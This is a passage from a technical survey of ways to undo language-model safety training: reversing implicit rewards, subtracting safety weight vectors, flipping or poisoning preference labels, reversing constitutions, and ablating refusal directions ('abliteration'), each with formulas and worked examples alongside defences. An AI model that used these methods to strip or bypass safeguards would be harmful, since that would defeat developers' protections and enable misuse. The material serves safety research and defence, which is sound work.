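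The recovered reward also depends heavily on exact wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones trained on the same data. An implicit reward model scores a reply by the log ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to it. The implicit models were usually less accurate than the ordinary ones when the replies were paraphrased or translated. Reversing this kind of score might steer a model away from the aligned version's habitual phrases as much as toward harm.

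An implicit reward can nevertheless identify correct answers that its own model cannot produce. In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, the task was to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but its model never produced a correct route. Emulated disalignment cannot exploit this ability, because it only reweights outputs the base model already produces.

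Despite these flaws, the score tracks safety. For the pairs Zhou and colleagues examined, safe replies generally scored higher than harmful replies to the same requests.

### Tests on four model families

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-1 with Vicuna, Llama-2 with Llama-2-chat, Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, and Alpaca with Beaver. Alpaca already followed instructions but had no safety training. The researchers took 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests from each of three public datasets. They scored the replies with two classifiers: OpenAI's, which used only the reply, and Meta's Llama Guard, which also used the request. The reversed combination had the highest rate of harmful replies in 43 of the 48 comparisons.

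The table gives the average harmful rates. The base-only method replaces the aligned model in the formula with the base model, which is instructed to be harmless.

| Family | Aligned model, told to misbehave | Base model, told to misbehave | Base-only method | Base and aligned combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama-2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
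| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

Using the aligned model added 6 to 10 percentage points over the best method that did not use it. Showing the base model five examples of good, safe answers did not make up the difference, so the aligned model seems to contain information about harm that prompting does not easily reproduce.

But these rates are a poor guide to practical danger. Half of the requests were harmless, and the combination often gave harmful replies to those too. On the harmless requests from Anthropic's dataset, Llama Guard flagged 23.5% of the Llama-2 combination's replies, compared with 5.3% for the base model told to misbehave. The researchers attribute this to both models continuing a hostile text once a reply opens with hostile words. Neither classifier measures whether a reply would help someone carry out a harmful act.

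Raising α increased the harmful rate at first and then lowered it, as the replies became repetitive and finally nonsensical. The same happened with Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The formula suggests a reason, since it can give a junk token a large weight. Suppose the token has a probability of one in a million under the base model and one in a trillion under the aligned model. With α = 1, its weight is (10⁻⁶)²/10⁻¹² = 1, which is more than the weight of any of the three replies in the example. Christian and colleagues had the same problem when they used raw log differences as scores, and got better results by weighting each difference by the token's average probability under the two models.

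The method also departs from the exact formula by working one token at a time. The exact formula requires a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute, so Zhou and colleagues apply the formula to each next token and rescale the probabilities at every step. This ignores how an opening might continue. If replies A, B and C were the possible continuations of some opening, the exact formula would multiply that opening's weight by 1.82, the sum of the base²/aligned column. The per-token version omits this factor, so it makes openings too rare when the models disagree strongly about what should follow.

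### Whether stronger alignment makes reversal worse

Like West and Aydin, Zhou and colleagues argue that more effort spent on making a model safe creates more potential for harm if someone reverses it.

To test this claim, Zhou and colleagues used direct preference optimisation on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless preference dataset to make seven aligned versions of one base model. The versions differed in how much the reward counted relative to the KL penalty. They also made seven harmful versions by training directly on the reversed preferences. They then combined each aligned version with the base model, using several values of α, and scored the replies to harmful requests with a reward model they had trained on the same dataset.

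Up to a point, the safer the aligned model was, the more harmful the combination became. With α = 1, the combination scored as more harmful than the models trained directly on reversed preferences. But with the most strongly aligned versions, the combination was much less harmful than the directly trained models and often produced only brief replies. The researchers suspect that the per-token approximation caused this.

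The algebra supports a narrower claim than theirs. Doubling the weight of the reward during alignment doubles the log differences between replies, which has the same effect on the reversed distribution as doubling α. In the three-reply example, doubling the weight would cut the aligned model's probability of reply C from 0.37% to 0.02%, and reversal with α = 1 would then raise it to 84%. An attacker could get the same 84% from the original aligned model by setting α = 2. In the ideal case, then, stronger training on the same reward gives an attacker nothing they couldn't get by increasing α. A more accurate reward would help the attacker, and so might a stronger signal if the approximations add noise.

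Another experiment in the paper suggests that the effect is modest. Llama-1, Llama-2 and Alpaca share a vocabulary, so the researchers could swap the aligned models while keeping the base model and α fixed. Meta had explicitly optimised Llama-2-chat for safety, and it resisted the instruction to misbehave better than Vicuna did. Replacing Vicuna with Llama-2-chat raised the combination's harmful rate by only 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the base model.

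### What an attacker gains from the pair

Emulated disalignment requires the full output probabilities of both models and a shared vocabulary, which in practice usually means open-weight models from one family. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the few top probabilities that some commercial services reveal would be enough. West and Aydin suggest a method that requires only text, though they did not test it. An aligned model will readily correct slanted statements, and an attacker could train another model to undo those corrections.

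Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune a model on harmful examples. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, a 2026 paper, reports that full fine-tuning of this kind eventually breaks any small open-weight model. In one test, a Qwen model reached 80% compliance in fewer than 20 training steps on average.

Fine-tuning probably does more damage than combining the two models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 85% of the fine-tuned models' replies received the top harm rating. Llama Guard flagged 48% to 60% of the Llama-2 combination's replies to harmful requests, depending on the dataset. The comparison is rough because the models, requests and judges differed. Emulated disalignment needs no training or harmful examples, but it has to run two models for every token. If a developer released only one of the two models, an attacker could still fine-tune it.

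The underlying model's abilities may matter more than the method of attack. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They found that the dangerous capabilities this exposed increased with model size.

Emulated disalignment was tested on models from 2023, and there seems to be no published test of it on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer evidence comes from defensive uses of the same arithmetic. Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured, which pushes a model further in the direction of its safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 47.5% to 0.2% and left most measures of ability nearly unchanged.

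*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a way to find faults introduced by training by exaggerating the difference between a model before and after it. Goodfire's researchers fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model then gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification raised this to one in 30. The method finds rare faults but cannot measure how common they are.

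Such audits do not always need the original model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with a reference model, which could be a model given a safety instruction when the base was unavailable. Withholding base models would therefore not stop auditors or attackers from making this kind of comparison, but it would hinder studies such as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which used published checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 to track how safety changed across training stages.

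### Subtracting weights

An attacker can also modify the weights directly. Task arithmetic, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Ilharco and colleagues, treats the change in a model's weights from fine-tuning as a vector, δ = θ_tuned − θ_start. Adding a multiple of δ to the starting weights strengthens the trained behaviour, and subtracting one, θ_start − λδ, pushes the model away from it. If δ comes from safety training, subtraction moves the base model further from its aligned version. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. Both sets of weights must come from the same starting model, as *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes, so a shared vocabulary is not enough.

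Developers can use the same operation for protection. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) fine-tunes a copy of a model on harmful data and subtracts the largest resulting changes from the original. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) obtains its vector from two models, one trained on preferred replies and the other on replies to avoid. In both cases, flipping the sign would make harmful replies more likely.

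*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a Llama-2 model's safety harder to remove by amplifying the main components of the difference between the aligned and base models' weights. After fine-tuning on a malicious dataset, the modified model complied with 9% of harmful requests, compared with 63% for the unmodified one. After another fine-tuning attack, the modified model still complied with 42%, compared with 84% for the unmodified one.

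Reversing the whole difference would probably be a clumsy attack, because it would be likely to damage useful skills as well as refusals. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied the main directions of the aligned-minus-base difference in five Llama and Qwen models. Restricting later training to those directions made both useful and harmful training more effective than restricting it to random directions did. Removing those directions from training on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples reduced mathematical ability along with harmfulness. These results also count against West and Aydin's premise that alignment separates "good versus bad" from everything else a model has learned, at least in the weights.

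## Preference datasets and written principles

The attacks described so far start from a finished model. An attacker can also start earlier, with the preference pairs developers use to train such models, or with the written principles some developers use to produce those pairs.

### Swapping every label

To fit a reward model r with the Bradley–Terry formula, a developer minimises the loss

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

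where the sum runs over all the pairs in the dataset. Exchanging "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair changes the loss to

L_swapped(r) = −Σ log σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen))

= −Σ log σ((−r)(chosen) − (−r)(rejected)) = L(−r).

If a reward model r best fits the original preference pairs, −r best fits the same pairs with the preferences swapped. Anyone who has the pairs can therefore train the reversed reward model directly.

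Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the same loss without a separate reward model. It puts β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of r(y), where π is the language model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. Swapping the labels reverses these log ratios, so in the ideal case the result is

π_swapped(y) ∝ π_ref(y)² / π_DPO(y),

where π_DPO is the model that the original labels would have produced. This is the formula for emulated disalignment with α = 1. In theory, then, someone who has the model from before and after DPO can get the same reversed model as someone who has the preference data. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues the two routes did not match exactly.

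Flipping labels at random weakens a reward, but reverses it only when more than half of the labels are flipped. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.9. If someone flips 5% of the labels, A wins 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the comparisons, and the difference falls to 2.3. With 30% of the labels flipped, it is still 0.75.

### Reversing a public dataset

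Someone who reverses a public dataset to train their own model can swap every label because they don't need to avoid detection. But to tamper unnoticed with data that another developer will use, a person has to leave most of it unchanged, so which labels they swap matters much more.

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, is an obvious dataset to reverse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how its two parts were collected. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers reversed the harmlessness labels for training, so an attacker who swaps them restores the workers' original choices.

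The paper contains two conflicting views of this risk. Bai and colleagues argue that researchers should share such data. They accept that language models can be used for harm, but write that "it seems that no such argument can be made for alignment data." On the next page they warn that anyone who can optimise for harmlessness can "flip the sign", citing the GPT-2 accident. The warning is about training techniques, but the derivation above implies that it applies to the data too.

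A full label swap probably offers an attacker little, because leaving out the harmlessness half of the data has much of the same effect. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, usually favouring the more harmful reply. Chat models trained only to be helpful were also far easier to provoke. Such a model already assists with harmful requests and stays useful for everything else. Swapped labels would add a preference for harm itself, which doesn't help someone who wants competent advice on a particular crime.

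### Flipping a few labels in someone else's data

Many developers train models with software that other people wrote, which gives those people a chance to tamper. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, imagine a training platform that searches a customer's preference data for pairs on a chosen subject and secretly flips their labels. In their test, the customer wanted to reduce hate speech. When the platform flipped all the relevant pairs it found, one small reward model's accuracy fell from about 66% to 59%, and another's from about 67% to 63%. Both models were weak even with clean data, so a customer might well attribute the drop to noise.

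Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, show how much the choice of pairs matters. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features people can interpret, to find features related to safety. They used these features to rank the pairs by how strongly each one taught the reward model to favour safe behaviour. Then they flipped the labels of the top-ranked pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data.

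The table shows how accurately the 3-billion-parameter model picked the better reply on a standard benchmark. With clean data, it scored 94.9 on safety and 89.1 on ordinary chat.

| Choice of pairs to flip | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 90.2 | 84.6 |
| By difference in reward | 93.2 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 |
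| By safety features | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

Flipping about 500 well-chosen preference pairs lowered the model's safety score by 8 points, while flipping ten times as many random pairs lowered it by 1. The smaller model lost 9 points at the lower flip rate and about 21 at the higher. Choosing pairs by difference in reward also reduced safety, but it severely lowered the chat score, which would alert a developer. The chat score did not change when Shi and colleagues chose pairs by safety features.

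At 75%, the reward model still scores the safer reply higher in three comparisons out of four, so the attack weakened the safeguard but did not reverse it. Shi and colleagues tested only reward models, and a chat model trained with the weakened reward model might lose more safety or less. The attack also requires access to the whole dataset and a reward model trained on it. A platform like the one in Entezami and Naseh's scenario would have both, but a single dishonest labeller would not.

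Developers can also use the ranking to clean a dataset. When Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs, the larger model's safety score rose from 94.9 to 96.5. If a developer publishes such a ranking to help others find bad labels, attackers can also use it to choose which correct labels to flip.

An attacker who can add pairs has more freedom than one who can only flip labels. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new pairs amounting to 1–5% of the original data to make a model praise or criticise a chosen company or group, a form of retargeting. For HH-RLHF, reward models preferred the planted replies to the original good ones in an average of 22% of comparisons when trained on clean data and 88% when trained on poisoned data. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 71.8%. Baumgärtner and colleagues found the planted pairs hard to detect, but using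 separate data for the reward model and the language model made the attack less effective.

### The effect of one flipped label

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives mathematically how a flipped label affects DPO. Its main theorem covers log-linear models, in which the probability of a reply y is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(y)). Here ψ(y) is a fixed list of numbers describing the reply, and training adjusts only the weights θ.

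For a single pair, let v = ψ(chosen) − ψ(rejected), and let z be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The pair's contribution to the gradient is

−β·(1 − σ(z))·v with the original label, and

β·σ(z)·v with the flipped label.

Both contributions depend on θ through z, but their difference is βv, which does not depend on θ. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training, and an attacker can calculate the shift before training begins.

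To make training settle on a particular target model, the attacker has to cancel the gradient of the clean loss at that model. If that gradient is g, the attacker needs a set of label flips that shift it by a total of −g. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but Yang and colleagues give two methods that work under certain conditions. They tested the methods on 50 real preference pairs with a target that seven particular flips would reach, and both found all seven.

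The same geometry yields certificates of robustness, which are proofs that no attack below a certain size can reach a given target. Suppose that no single shift is longer than B, and that μ measures how closely any two shifts line up, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. The sum of K shifts then has a squared length of at most

B²·(K + μK(K − 1)).

If this is less than the squared length of g, no choice of K flips can reach the target exactly. For example, if g is ten times as long as B, the certificate rules out attacks with up to 9 flips when all the shifts are parallel, up to 20 when μ = 0.2, and up to 99 when the shifts are perpendicular. A varied dataset is therefore harder to poison than one full of near-duplicates, because an attacker cannot find many flips that push in the same direction.

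A dataset that fails the test may still be safe, since the bound assumes the worst case. A more serious weakness is that each certificate covers only one target model, and the defender does not know which target an attacker will choose. The result also applies only loosely to chatbots. When training changes a whole neural network, the shift from a flip generally depends on the current weights, so the attacker can no longer calculate it once in advance.

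### Discarding the most influential pairs

Flipping a label reverses the direction of βv but doesn't change its length, so a defender can calculate how much damage each pair could do without knowing which labels are false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) base a defence on this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The defender assumes that an attacker has flipped at most K labels, then either removes the K pairs with the longest βv or gives them less weight.

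The main tests used 160,000 pairs of human preferences from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. Yang and colleagues measured how far the resulting model diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, ordinary DPO diverged by 0.155, and removing the top K pairs cut this to 0.018. This test favoured the defence, which removed the same pairs that the attacker had flipped. Against a more sophisticated attack aimed at a specific target model, the best version of the defence diverged by 0.118, compared with 0.130 for DPO that had the same extra penalty for moving away from the starting model but removed no pairs.

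The defence discards good data along with bad. In tests on three datasets, including HH-RLHF, versions that combined trimming with the extra penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the loss of clean data and the extra penalty could do more harm than the attack. Shi and colleagues, however, did their damage by flipping between 0.5% and 5%. The pairs that matter most for safety also may not have the longest βv, which reflects only how different the two replies are. The defence therefore seems poorly suited to a small attack on safety, although nobody appears to have tested it against one.

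### Harmful text among the rejected replies

Even with correct labels, a preference dataset includes the replies that people rejected, and in a harmlessness dataset many of these are harmful. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 conversations in which workers had tried to make a model misbehave, in the same public repository as HH-RLHF. Their datasheet includes a warning that the text may be upsetting and covers subjects such as abuse, violence and self-harm. They also warn that someone could use the conversations to make a model more harmful, and state that nobody should. A few months earlier, Bai and colleagues, including Ganguli, had written that no argument about harm applied to alignment data.

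Anthropic withheld the classifier that rated these conversations for harm, but published its rating of each one. Someone could train a rough copy of the classifier on the conversations and their ratings.

Finding the harmful text takes no skill, because the labels mark it. An attacker could fine-tune a model on the rejected replies alone. This approach worked well with other harmful examples in Liu and colleagues' tests. The rejected replies would serve mainly as examples of compliance with harmful requests. They are unlikely to teach a capable model dangerous facts, because they come from 2022 models with at most 52 billion parameters, and Ganguli and colleagues did not check the accuracy of even the web addresses and phone numbers in them.

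A developer cannot solve the problem by deleting the rejected replies, because both the Bradley–Terry loss and DPO need the worse reply for comparison. Deletion would also leave some harmful text in the dataset. The workers only had to say which of two replies was more harmful, and sometimes both were harmful.

### Principles in place of labels

Written principles can replace much of the human labelling. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method in which developers write a short list of principles for good behaviour, called a constitution. A language model criticises and rewrites its own replies using these principles. A model then judges which of two replies better follows the principles, producing preference pairs about harmlessness without human labellers. Anthropic started with a model trained only on human feedback about helpfulness and used the constitution to make it harmless.

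The constitution is also a safety tool, and anyone can reverse it by editing the text. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Constitutional AI*, wrote four principles that call for different kinds of harm and used them in a similar process. Llama3-8B answered 30,000 harmful prompts, criticised its answers for not being harmful enough, and revised them four times. The researchers fine-tuned the model on some of the results, then trained it further with a reward model that favoured toxic replies. They present the method as a way to produce test data for safety research and say they have not released large toxic datasets.

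On the principle concerning illegal and unethical conduct, the average toxicity of the model's replies rose by 77.3% to 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, which implies a starting score of about 1.85. Fang and colleagues call the starting model a base model, but it refused harmful requests, so it was already aligned in the usual sense. Part of the rise is the loss of those refusals. The score is also not fully independent, because Llama3-70B both ranked the replies for training and graded the final model. Experts checked only a small sample.

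As with other reversed rewards, training for toxicity damaged the text. Asked for help breaking into an actress's photo account, one version of the model wrote about making a virus and then repeated itself. Fang and colleagues added a stabiliser that limits how confident the reward model can become about any one pair, and the coherence score rose from 2.82 to 3.24, or about 15%. But even without the stabiliser, the trained model scored higher for coherence than the starting model. In one part of the study, coherence meant logical consistency in fulfilling the harmful request, and a brief refusal scores badly on that measure. The scores are therefore weak evidence that reversed training makes a model write less coherently than before.

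### What a published constitution adds

The experiment does not show that a published constitution helps an attacker. Fang and colleagues wrote the harmful principles themselves, in a few lines each, and did not test whether reversing an existing constitution would have worked better. They also did not compare their four principles with a bare instruction to be as harmful as possible.

The benefit to an attacker is probably small, because a constitution describes harm in general terms that most adults could supply unaided, and the model provides all the detail. Fang and colleagues conclude that their method draws out abilities the model already had. A long constitution that discusses difficult cases and ranks harms by severity might help more, since it could remind an attacker of categories they had overlooked. It would still help much less than tens of thousands of human judgments, which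 are expensive to collect.

*Reverse Constitutional AI* may matter more for its implications for preference datasets. If a model can use four principles to label replies as more or less harmful, an attacker has less need for a public dataset to reverse, so withholding one achieves less than it did in 2022. The attacker still needs harmful requests to start from, and Fang and colleagues took theirs from a red-teaming collection.

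Written principles also make retargeting cheaper. Bai and colleagues already considered it a legitimate concern that preference training could be used for censorship, fraud and misinformation. A government that wanted a chatbot to avoid criticizing its leaders would have to pay people to judge thousands of replies if it used human labels, but with a constitution it could write the standard in a sentence and have a model do the judging. It could do this without anyone else's constitution, because the method has been public since 2022.

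## Refusal directions

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals by finding the refusal direction and deleting it. Unlike tampering with preference data, this requires no training. Finding the direction requires a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, but no answers to either.

Researchers run the model on both sets of requests and record its activations. If μ₁ is the average activation for the harmful requests and μ₀ the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is

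r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖,

where dividing by the length of the difference makes r one unit long. The dot product h·r then measures how far an activation h extends along r. Adding a multiple of r to h makes refusal more likely. Replacing h with h − (h·r)r, an operation known as projecting r out, leaves h with no component along r at all.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers instead of thousands, and the model refuses whenever h·r is greater than 4. The harmful requests in the table have an average activation of (5, 4) and the harmless ones an average of (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so r = (0.8, 0.6).

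| Request | Activation h | h·r | After projecting r out | h·r after adding 5r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (4, 4) | 5.6 | (−0.48, 0.64) | 10.6 |
| Harmful 2 | (6, 4) | 7.2 | (0.24, −0.32) | 12.2 |
| Harmless 1 | (0, 2) | 1.2 | (−0.96, 1.28) | 6.2 |
| Harmless 2 | (2, 0) | 1.6 | (0.72, −0.96) | 6.6 |

The unmodified model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. Projection sets all four components along r to zero, so the model answers everything. Adding 5r makes it refuse everything. The four activations still differ after projection because it keeps whatever is perpendicular to r. In a real model, almost everything the model represents about a request can be perpendicular to r, so projection can remove the model's refusals without removing its abilities.

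Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, write the operation as h − s(h·r)r, where s sets the strength. Setting s = 1 removes the direction, and a negative s amplifies it. In the example, s = −1 doubles every component. The harmful requests rise to 11.2 and 14.4, while the harmless ones rise only to 2.4 and 3.2, and the model still answers them. With s = −2, the second harmless request reaches 4.8 and the model refuses it too. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also uses one vector with both signs, adding it to make a model refuse harmless requests and subtracting it to make the model comply with harmful ones.

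An attacker can also make the change permanent by editing the model's weights. A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx, and replacing W with W − r(rᵀW) removes the output's component along the refusal direction r for every input. Practitioners call this edit abliteration, and the edited model runs like any other.

### From small models to a 320-billion-parameter one

The method goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, with little loss of ability, and adding it caused the models to refuse harmless ones. All 13 models were dense, meaning that they use every weight to process every token. Many large open models now use a mixture of experts instead, in which each token passes through only a few of several hundred sub-networks. It was unclear whether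 a single direction would still control refusal in these models.

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, September 2026) tested this on GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with about 320 billion parameters. On seven sets of harmful requests, the model's refusal rates ranged from 51% to 100% before the edit and from 8% to 48% after it. Its scores on four tests of ability changed by at most one percentage point, although the data for one test of general knowledge cannot rule out a drop of 3.7 points. The original model refused 6 of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the edited model refused none.

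Shi and colleagues also removed a random direction, at right angles to the refusal direction, to check whether removing any direction from thousands of weight matrices might disrupt a model enough to stop it refusing. On StrongREJECT, the unedited model refused 99.3% of requests. It refused 32.0% without the refusal direction and 98.7% without the random one. They tested only one random direction, so the result is only suggestive about arbitrary directions in general, but the 67-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

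The edit worked much less well on some subjects. On StrongREJECT, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, but only 15% of those about illegal goods and services. Shi and colleagues then fitted between 1 and 12 directions specifically to the three resistant subjects. Refusals on those subjects fell from 98.6% to between 20% and 47%. Adding directions did not steadily reduce refusals, and it left more replies unfinished, which by itself lowers the refusal count.

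The mechanism behind the remaining refusals is unknown. These refusals offer little protection against the most serious misuse. On HarmBench, the edited model refused none of the 31 requests about cybercrime and 3 of the 19 about chemical and biological harm. These are small samples from a single model.

### Newer models against their predecessors

Developers have had two years to respond to the 2024 finding, so newer models might be harder to edit. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer open models. Young removed refusals with several methods that use refusal directions, and with one that adjusts the weights until the model's internal response to harmful requests resembles its response to harmless ones. An automatic judge then counted refusals among 972 harmful requests not used in the editing.

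The table shows how many percentage points more the newer model refused than the older one.

| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based removal (average) | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
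| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Removing refusals was therefore not always harder on newer models. Several of the newer models also refused more to begin with, which explains some of the positive figures. The OLMo pair shows the clearest sign of added resistance. The two models behaved almost identically before removal, but direction-based removal left far more refusals in the newer one. Optimisation-based removal showed no such gap.

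Most of the other differences are uncertain. When Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair, the refusal rate of an edited model changed by a median of 9.4 points, and the 14.2-point difference in the last row disappeared. Gemma's increase under direction-based removal came entirely from a set of malicious-code requests that Young compiled, and it reversed on the public test sets.

The results also describe attacks with a fixed budget, so a model that seems to resist the removal of its refusals in one test may not resist a more persistent attacker. The most compliant of Young's edited versions of Qwen3.8-27B refused 14.0% of the harmful requests, while a version that someone else had already published refused 1.4%.

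A model can seem to resist the removal of its refusal direction because the direction was poorly estimated. When Dang and Ngo removed the standard direction from the last activations before the output, Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and Gemma-2-9B broke down into repetition for half of the requests. They traced both failures to a part of the estimated direction that also appears in ordinary text. Correcting the direction raised the attack's success rate by 29 and 46 percentage points on the two models that had seemed hardest to edit.

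### One direction, several or a nonlinear structure

A model may represent refusal with several directions even if removing a single direction stops most refusals. Suppose that violent requests have the activation (5, 0), fraudulent ones (0, 5) and harmless ones (0, 0), and that the model refuses if either number is greater than 3. This model has two refusal directions, and if we delete the one for violence, it still refuses fraudulent requests. But averaging over both kinds of harm gives r = (0.71, 0.71), and projecting that out turns the harmful activations into (2.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5). No number is now greater than 3, so the model refuses neither kind of request. With a threshold of 2, it would still refuse both.

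Real models show a similar pattern. In February 2026, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned safety, and others covered requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Removing a single direction led Gemma to answer at most 14% of the requests it had refused, Llama 39% and Qwen 74%, and usually far fewer. Removing a direction averaged over all eleven kinds raised these figures to 81%, 70% and 87%.

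Adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Joad and colleagues conclude that the choice of direction mainly affects how the model refuses. For example, one direction produces remarks about being a machine, and another produces warnings about the law. At the strengths used for their main results, the models refused almost every request, including harmless ones, so some of the similarity arises because refusal rates could hardly go higher. They report the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones at lower strengths. An analysis of the models' internal features found that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while many other features are specific to one or a few kinds.

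*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A single direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in general. Other researchers have found families of directions, called concept cones, in which every direction can control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises this work along with evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after someone has suppressed its refusals.

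Some evidence that refusal has a many-sided structure is weaker than it looks. *Refusal Steering* (2025) examined refusals on sensitive topics in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and concluded that information about refusal is spread over many dimensions, because the steering vector had many sizeable entries. But a vector with many non-zero entries is still one direction. The vector (0.8, 0.6) in the first example has two non-zero entries, but it would have only one if an axis were drawn along it.

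A nonlinear structure would be a more serious problem for direction-based attacks. If harmful requests surrounded the harmless ones, for example at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3) with harmless requests at (0, 0), the two averages would coincide and the formula for r would give no direction. Removing either axis would leave half the refusals in place. According to Young, visualisations are so far the only evidence for such a structure in real models.

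The best defence depends on which of these possibilities is true. If refusal relies on one direction, the defender can try to disguise that direction or train the model to refuse without it. If there are several, protecting one may give a false sense of security, since an attacker can estimate another from different requests. If the structure is nonlinear, simple averages would not capture it, but the optimisation-based method might still work because it does not require a direction to exist. Current evidence suggests that there are several related directions with a large common part. An attacker can exploit the common part, and the refusals that survive are probably those that depend most on components outside it.

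### What resists removal

If refusals survive because they have support elsewhere in the model, varied safety training should make them harder to remove. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compared ten models with edited copies of themselves on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Six of the ten were versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model, pretrained with different safety measures. The most robust version combined filtered data, unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, tags marking harmful material, and examples of refusals. It refused most harmful requests both before and after the edit. A version with only the filtering and rewriting refused the largest number of harmful requests before the edit, but the edit removed many of those refusals.

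Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. None of the six versions was trained on refusals alone, and adding refusals to the rewritten text made the model more robust. The claim relies more on ordinary open models such as Llama 3.3, which lost many refusals, but those differ from the small model in many other ways. Qwen3 lost none in the same test. This may reflect the limits of the attack more than the robustness of the model, because an undefended 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 later did badly against a wider set of attacks by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*.

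Developers can also train a finished model to withstand the edit. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes a method that simulates removing the refusal direction during training, so that the model learns to stay safe without it. The method cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 49% on an otherwise undefended model. On two models that already had defences against harmful fine-tuning, the rate fell from 80% to 64% and from 76% to 55%.

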